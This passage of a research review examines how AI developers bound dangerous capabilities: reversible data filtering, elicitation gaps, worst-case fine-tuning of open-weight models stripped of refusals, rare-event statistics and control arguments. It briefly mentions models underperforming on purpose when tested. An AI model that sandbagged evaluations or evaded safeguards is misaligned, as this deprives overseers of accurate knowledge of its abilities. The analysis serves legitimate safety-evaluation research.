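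In the Deep Ignorance project, O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models were substantially resistant to this fine-tuning, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo methods that suppress knowledge after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge at all.

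Supplied documents were harder to guard against. To stop the filtered models from using the abstracts, O'Brien and colleagues had to add circuit breaking, which disrupts how a finished model processes harmful text. An attacker could still succeed by both fine-tuning the model and giving it the documents.

It isn't clear how much protection 10,000 steps provide. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with suitable training text could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter with less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the computing is cheap but expect the text to be the real obstacle. They cite a report that the public test and its accompanying documents, which cover only the harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

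Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. But the missing sequences are mostly public, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. A developer therefore achieves little by removing data that anyone can download.

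These experiments also give some evidence about whether models can reconstruct what a filter removes. Filtering left the Deep Ignorance models with over 90% of their training documents, but they still scored no better than chance on the harder test. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families and didn't make up the loss with what they learned from the others. Further training on permitted, non-viral proteins recovered part of one lost skill, predicting the effects of mutations. It closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

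Filtering training data has so far become more effective as models get larger, although one might expect larger models to be better at filling in what is missing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They deleted individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English pages. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much compute. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth as much.

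But that model had 1.8 billion weights and the largest protein model had 3 billion, both far smaller than today's leading systems. The two teams also got conflicting results on how resistance to fine-tuning changes with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

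Researchers are still finding ways to make filtering more robust. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during training. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines the unwanted knowledge to a set of weights that the developer can later delete. This method removed biology from a small model more cleanly than filtering did, and it held up better when some documents were mislabeled.

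Companies reveal little about how they filter for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detecting individual harms to future versions.

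### What an inventory would add

Knowing that a model lacks some piece of knowledge would help a safety case if the gap ruled out a disaster, as a missing ability can. The gap can do this only if attackers can't fill it from a document, a search engine or a fine-tuning dataset. Secret information might meet this condition, as might skills that people learn only by hand in a laboratory, but most textbook material would not.

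A full inventory could reveal knowledge in areas that nobody had thought to test, which filtering can't do. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot's inventory contained thousands of accurate entries about how one make of railway signal fails. No company in the earlier comparison lists railway signalling as a domain. Engineers who saw those entries could ask whether the model might help someone cause a crash, and add the domain if the answer worried them. If somebody later thought of a new hazard, developers could also use the inventory to check their existing models' knowledge of it at once.

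A complete inventory would help less with hazards that depend on a model's behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text often failed to make models behave better, even though filters for scientific facts worked well. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a propensity such as writing abusive replies doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Similarly, a list of everything a model has learned about fraud wouldn't show whether the model would commit it.

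The inventory's entries on railways would only help the engineers decide what to investigate, and they would still have to test whether the model could use that knowledge to plan an attack.

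## How is a dangerous capability bounded, and how tight is the bound?

Developers bound a dangerous capability by trying hard to get a model to do a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it. If the model fails, they argue that it can't do the dangerous task. The bound is tight if nobody is likely to get much better performance from the model than the testers did. This argument can be convincing for weak models, but the bound is often loose for the strongest models of 2026, and in some domains developers no longer claim to have one.

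### From a disaster to a test

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave an early and detailed account of the inability argument. In their version the argument makes a strong claim, that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. It has six steps:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, identifies strategies that users or the system itself could follow to cause a catastrophe.
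2. The red team designs *proxy tasks*, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability at these tasks.
5. The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good as the users and the system at thinking of harmful strategies.

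Developers need proxy tasks because testing directly whether a model can, say, build a weapon would be dangerous. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the disaster is an AI system that earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has substantial resources. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

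Like the missing ability in the power-grid example, the proxy task has to be necessary for the disaster, but it doesn't have to be sufficient. A system that can open an account is still far from supporting itself. OpenAI similarly says in its 2026 framework that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It is also hard to find a task that is necessary. In the Mechanical Turk example, a system that couldn't get past the sign-up page might still earn money by selling software.

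In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute worked out the method in detail for cyberattacks. They started from the claim that a model adds no unacceptable cyber risk and broke it into smaller claims until they reached ones that a test can settle.

One of these smaller claims concerns a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in the software that runs critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next kind of attacker.

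The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a random string of characters that the testers hid there. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. To interpret the model's score, the testers also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only a search engine. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the challenges and non-experts solve 10%. If non-experts solve 14% with the model's help, the model hasn't turned them into apprentices, but if they solve 45%, they have reached apprentice level and the claim is false.

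Giving volunteers a chatbot is only one way to run the test. A skilled attacker could instead build an agent, a program that lets the model use software tools and take many steps by itself. The agent might do better than the attacker would by asking the model questions, so Goemans and colleagues want testers to try both methods wherever the threat model requires it.

They suggest that developers test at least the "easiest" threat models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with simple attacks, it probably can't help with difficult ones. This saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model's mix of abilities may be very unlike a person's, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

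Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. Testers at a company that wants to release a model have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. A government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers lack. Nobody can design a test for a kind of cyberattack that doesn't exist yet, so for these the template relies on watching for new attacks after release and taking the model offline if necessary. That may be too slow, and it doesn't work at all for a model whose weights are public. They offer the template as a proof of concept and assume some of its claims without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main reasons a test might miss an ability.

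### Why a failed test proves less than a successful one

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a model's minimum level of ability but not its maximum. The gap between the two depends on how much more somebody else could get out of the same model than the testers did.

Let s be the best score the testers achieve, and c the best score that anyone could achieve with the same model. Leaving aside luck and cheating, s can't be higher than c. The difference between them, g = c − s, is the elicitation gap. If T is the capability threshold, then

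s ≥ T shows that the model has reached the threshold, while
s + g < T shows that it hasn't.

The testers can measure s, but they have to estimate g. A test score by itself is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, while a safety case needs an upper bound. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, because people keep finding better techniques and building better software around models.

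Fine-tuning should make g smaller, but Clymer and colleagues give several reasons it may not reduce g to zero. The examples may demonstrate one way of doing the task when the model could only have succeeded in another. They may also be too few or too similar, or the training process may fail to find a good solution. Clymer and colleagues considered training on human demonstrations the best method available at the time. They put less weight on failures after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, because a model that never finds a good approach gets no reward to learn from. Models may also underperform when they recognise that they are being tested, in which case g could be large without the testers knowing.

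Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions that turn a failed test into evidence of safety, and judge each one separately for misuse and for AI systems that act on their own:

| Assumption | Misuse by people | AI systems acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps justifiable, though difficult if the attacker is a well-resourced state | Much harder, because a system may notice threats that people don't |
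| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one | Perhaps justifiable, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how to justify, because a system may not need the proxy skill |
| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify, because testers must get close to the model's true limit |

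The last row matters most for the size of g. When the danger is misuse, the testers only have to do better than attackers will, and the developer can give them an advantage. It can let them fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary version. The testers' score may then be higher than any attacker's. This comparison doesn't apply when the danger is the system itself, because there is no human attacker to outdo.

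The fifth step of the inability argument, that the model will keep failing, raises another difficulty because the model may change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose safety cases largely stay valid until somebody changes the design. Many organisations build AI products on another company's model, which that company may update without telling them, so their safety case may describe a model they no longer use.

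Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development should stop if the defence is inadequate. This rule would be very demanding, because Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions about future models. Even without the threat of a halt, publishing the assumptions would let readers of a safety case see how much of it comes from the test and how much from the developer's estimate of g.

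### Allowing for the gap

The simplest remedy is a *safety margin*. A developer who can't measure g can still argue that the model is so far below the threshold that no plausible g would close the distance. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on easier versions of the dangerous task to find out how far below the threshold they are. For example, if a model can't exploit a known flaw in a practice system, a better prompt is unlikely to enable it to attack a real one. They give GPT-2 as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

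The drawback of a wide margin is that the developer must take precautions for models that are probably harmless. The margin also runs out as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of evidence as potentially strong but weak in "scalability", meaning it won't work for very capable systems. They point out that an AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the tests are meant to detect.

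Another remedy is to do what the worst plausible attacker would do and measure the result. OpenAI tried this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The assumed attacker had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

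OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. They also used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

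The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The cybersecurity training achieved very little, and none of the other techniques the researchers tried for cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

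OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both domains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, which would have refused many of the questions. It gives some idea of the size of g, at least for techniques that OpenAI knew about. But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also didn't restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. And they relied mostly on reinforcement learning, which Clymer and colleagues consider weaker evidence when it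 fails. Wallace and colleagues did try training on successful examples in cybersecurity, but it didn't help.

The comparison with o3 can show that gpt-oss was below the threshold only if o3 was also below it, and OpenAI's judgement about o3 depended on tests too. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because successive releases could each add a little danger until the total became serious.

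Worst-case fine-tuning is expensive, since the testers need an attacker's budget and data. It also produces a model more dangerous than the one the company plans to release, and the company has to keep that more dangerous model secure. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its fine-tuned versions.

The last remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. OpenAI says in its 2026 framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In the notation above, it acts as though s + g ≥ T unless it has good reason to think otherwise. Users may therefore face refusals and restrictions because of an ability the model doesn't have. The rule also leaves a lot to judgement, because a company still has to decide how much evidence is enough to rule something out, and an optimistic company will settle for less than a cautious one.

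### What no successes in 300 attempts would mean

Testers also face an ordinary statistical problem, even if their methods are as good as the attackers'. Suppose they ask a model to find a flaw in a well-defended program 300 times and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of this result is the solution of

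(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If about 300 test attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. With no successes in n attempts, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. If attackers later make 100,000 attempts, the test result is compatible with anything from no successes to about 1,000.

The true rate might be far lower, or zero, but 300 attempts are too few to establish that. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a 97% chance of failing all 300, and attackers who made 100,000 attempts could still expect about ten successes. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

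The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model gets ten tries at each of 30 programs, and tends to get the same result each time on a given program, the test amounts to something closer to 30 independent attempts than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests used only five simulated networks. If those were a random sample of the networks an attacker might face, failure on all five would be compatible with the model being able to break into up to 45% of such networks.

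It also assumes that the test attempts are a fair sample of later attempts. This is doubtful when the later attempts come from attackers, who share prompts that work, choose the weakest targets and keep changing their methods.

How much a rare success matters depends on what an attacker loses by failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag challenges. They noted that this many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, where failed attempts have few consequences. Needing that many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network. In a biology laboratory, where one attempt may take weeks, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would be nearly useless.

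Researchers have found ways to learn about rare events without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions, without any special wording to get around their safety training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, so a few false alarms could have inflated the 74% figure.

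Angell and colleagues then made altered versions of the models that were more likely to give harmful answers. They sampled from these and corrected for the alteration by weighting each answer by

(probability of the answer under the real model) ÷ (probability under the altered model).

With this approach, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In the same study, harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one question may be of little use for a slightly different one.

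Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen with questions that nobody had asked yet. For each test question they estimated p, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For the riskiest questions, the score that only one question in n exceeds tends to rise in a straight line with log n. So they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger number of questions.

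Forecasts of the greatest misuse risk among 90,000 questions, based on only 900 questions, were within a factor of ten of the correct value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse experiments, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is still far more informative than knowing only that the number of successes lies between 0 and 1,000.

The method has two limits. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test questions and later questions come from the same source, though they note that attackers may adapt. They also studied propensity, meaning how readily a model gives certain answers or makes certain choices, rather than whether it can do something difficult. A model that can explain how to make a chemical but usually refuses will occasionally explain it, whereas a model too weak to find a certain kind of software flaw may never succeed, however often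 someone asks. The forecasts are therefore more useful for testing safeguards than for bounding ability.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Many threat models depend on what people can do with a model's help, so the most direct test is to give the model to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to eight weeks to learn skills that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

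The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the second could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Nobody received instructions or training beyond a safety course and four hours on how to use language models. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

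The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few completions, this result doesn't rule out that the models helped.

But so few people finished that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

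Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that a novice with a language model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

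Some of the other results suggest that the models helped. People who had them were more likely to grow cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single language model.

This upper bound is useful because it means a mid-2025 model is unlikely to have made novices like these ten times as successful at a typical task. But even with 153 people over eight weeks, the trial could only set the upper limit at a 2.6-fold increase. Whether that is low enough depends on the developer's threshold. A developer who considered a doubling dangerous couldn't use this result to rule one out.

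The bound also applies only to people who use the models as these participants did. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded an image, and a determined attacker might put more effort into learning to use the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better software built around the models. The models are now more than a year old. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

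### When testers run out of difficult tasks

All of this assumes that the testers have tasks the model fails. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in January that its test suite had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do, and that it was working to measure higher levels of ability.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*. It finds out how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model succeeds at nearly all one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and few 30-hour tasks, its horizon is about eight hours. The test needs tasks long enough that the model usually fails, because without those failures the results would barely constrain where the curve crosses 50%.

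In March, METR (2026) explained that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of drawing the curve would lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

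The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR said that when his colleagues call the measurement "extremely noisy", they really mean it.

These tasks come from software engineering and research, and a long horizon on them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. But any test can become too easy. If a model passes a test easily, the result puts no upper bound on its ability, so a developer can't use it to argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Harder tests would help, but a task that takes an expert several weeks is expensive to write, and someone has to pay experts to do it for comparison. So the bound tends to become looser as models become capable enough for it to matter.

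### After a model crosses the threshold

At some point a developer can no longer claim that its model is too weak to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues report that by the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Anthropic has also declared that its CB-1 threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, has been crossed.

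A developer in this position can still make an inability argument about a higher threshold, if there is one. For example, a model may be able to help someone make a known weapon but not design a new one. But the developer needs a different kind of safety case for the threshold the model has crossed.

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like showing that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet. Once he grows up, the diamond's owner has to show either that he is in jail or that he doesn't steal. A *control* argument relies on the equivalent of jail, which for a model means safeguards such as filters, monitoring and limits on who may use it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model won't cause harm even though it could, which depends on the model's propensities.

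A control argument has many of the same problems as an inability argument. A red team tries to get past the safeguards, and if it fails, the developer has to argue that attackers will fail too. Three hundred failed attempts to get past a filter leave the same 1% upper limit on the success rate as 300 failed attempts to find a software flaw. But a developer that keeps the weights secure can watch for successful attacks and repair the safeguards. Once a model is released, nobody can make other people's copies less capable.

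It is even harder to establish by testing that a model is trustworthy, because one rare input might make it misbehave, and the testers may never try that input. The developers originally replied to their critics that they need only know what a model can't do. But once a model crosses the threshold in a domain, they also need to know what it will do there and whether their safeguards will stop it.

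## Do results on listed domains limit what a model can do elsewhere?

A model's results in listed domains are some evidence of what it can do elsewhere, but they can't rule out a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. They support the developers' best answer to the critics, that a model too weak to plan a cyberattack is probably also too weak to cause a disaster nobody has thought of.

Developers can offer three arguments that a model with low scores in the listed domains is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. A model's abilities tend to rise together, so a low score in one domain suggests low scores in others. Most disasters may also require the same few skills, among others. And a new model usually resembles an older one that many people have used without causing a catastrophe.

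### Why scores rise together

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score many models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared eight benchmarks and found a positive correlation in all 28 pairs. Psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for the same pattern in people's test scores.

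Researchers can summarise the pattern with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then look for the weighted sum of the scores,

S = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ,

that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If all the weights are positive, S works like an average, and researchers often treat it as a common factor, or general ability, behind all the scores.

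They then calculate the share of the table's variation that S accounts for. For two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of r, the share is (1 + r) ÷ 2, so a correlation of 0.6 gives 80%. Even two unrelated benchmarks give 50%, so a 50% share is little evidence that two benchmarks are related, though it would be strong evidence of a relationship among twenty.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together for about 97%.

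Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on tests outside the eight, which measured how well models work as agents. They fitted a formula relating the components to the agent scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5, and it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do. This is close to what the developers' argument needs, because results on simple tests predicted a more complex ability in a stronger model. But fitting the formula required agent scores from the weaker models. Nobody has scores for a hazard that isn't on a list, so nobody can fit a formula for it.

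The models in that study are now old. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index is based on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty.

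Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, and 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, in data that run to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated nearly as well (a median of 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

These figures probably make general ability look like a better guide than it is. The benchmarks are inputs to the index, so some of the 0.90 comes from that overlap. The data also mix models of very different ages. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, which would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any test.

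A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well general ability predicts the differences between *recent* models. Suppose a domain has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability across all models, and that recent models vary only a third as much in general ability. If nothing else about the domain changes, the correlation among recent models is

(0.9 ÷ 3) ÷ √((0.9 ÷ 3)² + (1 − 0.9²)) ≈ 0.57.

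About two thirds of the variation among recent models would then come from something other than general ability.

### The typical domain and the most extreme one

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves room for surprises when there are many domains. Measure scores in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread around their average. A model's score in an unlisted domain is then

0.9 × (general ability) + error,

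where the error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. To score one full standard deviation above the prediction, the model needs an error 1 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 2.3 times the usual size. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens in about 1.1% of domains.

So for any one unlisted domain, the prediction is quite good. But suppose there are 100 of them with independent errors. The chance that the model scores at least one standard deviation too high somewhere is

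1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%,

or about two in three. The correlation limits what the model can do in a typical domain, but it doesn't limit the most extreme one nearly as well, and a catastrophe needs only one.

The result depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.95, the chance of an outlier among the 100 domains falls to about 7%. The lowest correlation between Epoch AI's index and any of its benchmarks was 0.46. If unlisted domains had that correlation, about 13% of them would be outliers, and the chance of at least one outlier among ten domains would be 75%.

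None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many unlisted domains there are, and most of them are harmless. For example, a model that was unexpectedly good at restoring old furniture would count as an outlier. Errors in related domains also tend to be correlated, which makes it less likely that there are any outliers, but more likely that there are several if there is one.

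Some evidence suggests that models that make more errors on one benchmark also make more on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a larger set of benchmarks than the 2024 study. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and all its weights were positive. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at using software to carry out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

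Epoch AI's analysis describes two possible reasons for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. The benchmark results would look much the same in both worlds. The analysis takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's work on long coding tasks didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

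The difference matters for unlisted hazards. In a deep world, test results would also apply to untested domains. In a contingent world, they would apply mainly to domains that developers had worked on, so a model might be much worse than expected at something nobody had trained it to do, which would be reassuring. But it might be much better than expected if specialised training data, bought for an ordinary commercial purpose, also taught a dangerous skill.

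One way to find out would be to test models on something unusual and see whether their scores rise with general ability. Epoch AI proposed this but hadn't done it. The test is hard to design because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it. A knowledge inventory would help, though developers say they don't need one.

Another drawback for developers is that the common factor can reassure people only about weak models. If a model does badly in every listed domain, the correlation suggests that it would do badly in unlisted ones too. But it also suggests that a model that does very well in the listed domains would do well in the others, including the dangerous ones. For a model as good at cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra, a strong common factor would be a reason to worry about what else it can do.

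### Skills that most disasters would need

An unusually high score in one domain may not matter if the model lacks other skills needed to cause a disaster. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model suddenly improves at one narrow thing, its other abilities will probably limit what it can do in any real task. For example, a model might become very good at finding weak points in a country's food supply, but someone who wanted to use it to cause a famine would still have to organise a long campaign, get into ports and warehouses, and recruit people who could keep a secret.

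This reasoning extends the earlier argument about A(r), the set of abilities that a route to disaster requires and the attackers lack. Suppose that for every route r, including those nobody has thought of, A(r) contains at least one of a few general skills, such as long-term planning, technical skill or influence over people. A model that lacks all of these skills can't make any route possible, and testers can establish this without knowing the routes.

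But testers can rule out unknown routes only if the model lacks *all* of the general skills. One missing ability is enough to rule out a known route, because testers know the route requires it. They don't know which skills an unknown route requires. If a model plans well and writes excellent code but can't persuade anyone, its weakness blocks only the unknown routes that depend on persuasion.

That makes the argument much weaker for the best models of 2026. Developers are trying hard to improve models' planning and technical work, because customers want both. In January METR was already running short of software and research tasks that the latest models couldn't do. A model's ability to influence people might still limit what it can do, but OpenAI has set no capability levels for it.

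Developers also have trouble identifying the bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for large AI developers, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members test for these bottlenecks. Experts in a field study past cases and work out which barriers have prevented severe harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. The forum lists specifying the bottlenecks correctly as one of the method's main challenges, even for known threats. The method is harder to apply to an unlisted hazard, which has no past cases to study and no recognised experts.

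Some hazards might avoid the usual bottlenecks. The simplest example would be a recipe that let anyone make something extremely destructive from ordinary goods in ten easy steps. A(r) would then contain only the recipe, and a model could supply it in a single answer without planning anything or persuading anyone. Shah and colleagues consider sudden improvements tolerable partly because their main risks depend on complex plans that a model must carry out reliably, but a model would need to get such a recipe right only once.

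It isn't clear that such a recipe exists. People have been experimenting with ordinary materials for a long time, and someone might well have found it by now if it were easy to find. But few people have known enough about many different fields to notice an unexpected combination. If finding the recipe required great technical skill, tests of that skill would give some warning, but they would give no further warning once a model had passed them.

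An attacker may also have all the general skills already. A government weapons programme employs plenty of planners and engineers and could be missing only the idea for a particular weapon. Testers who had never thought of that weapon wouldn't know to test a model for it.

Other hazards involve no attacker. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. The harm comes from something the model can't do, so evidence that it plans badly would be a reason for more concern. They also describe structural risks, in which many people, organisations and AI systems together cause harm that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

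They leave harm from mistakes and structural risks outside the scope of their approach. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment, and they think structural risks often require new norms or institutions. Both judgements are reasonable, but they mean that any argument that these risks are low has to rest on how people use the models rather than on tests of what the models can't do.

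### Small steps from a familiar model

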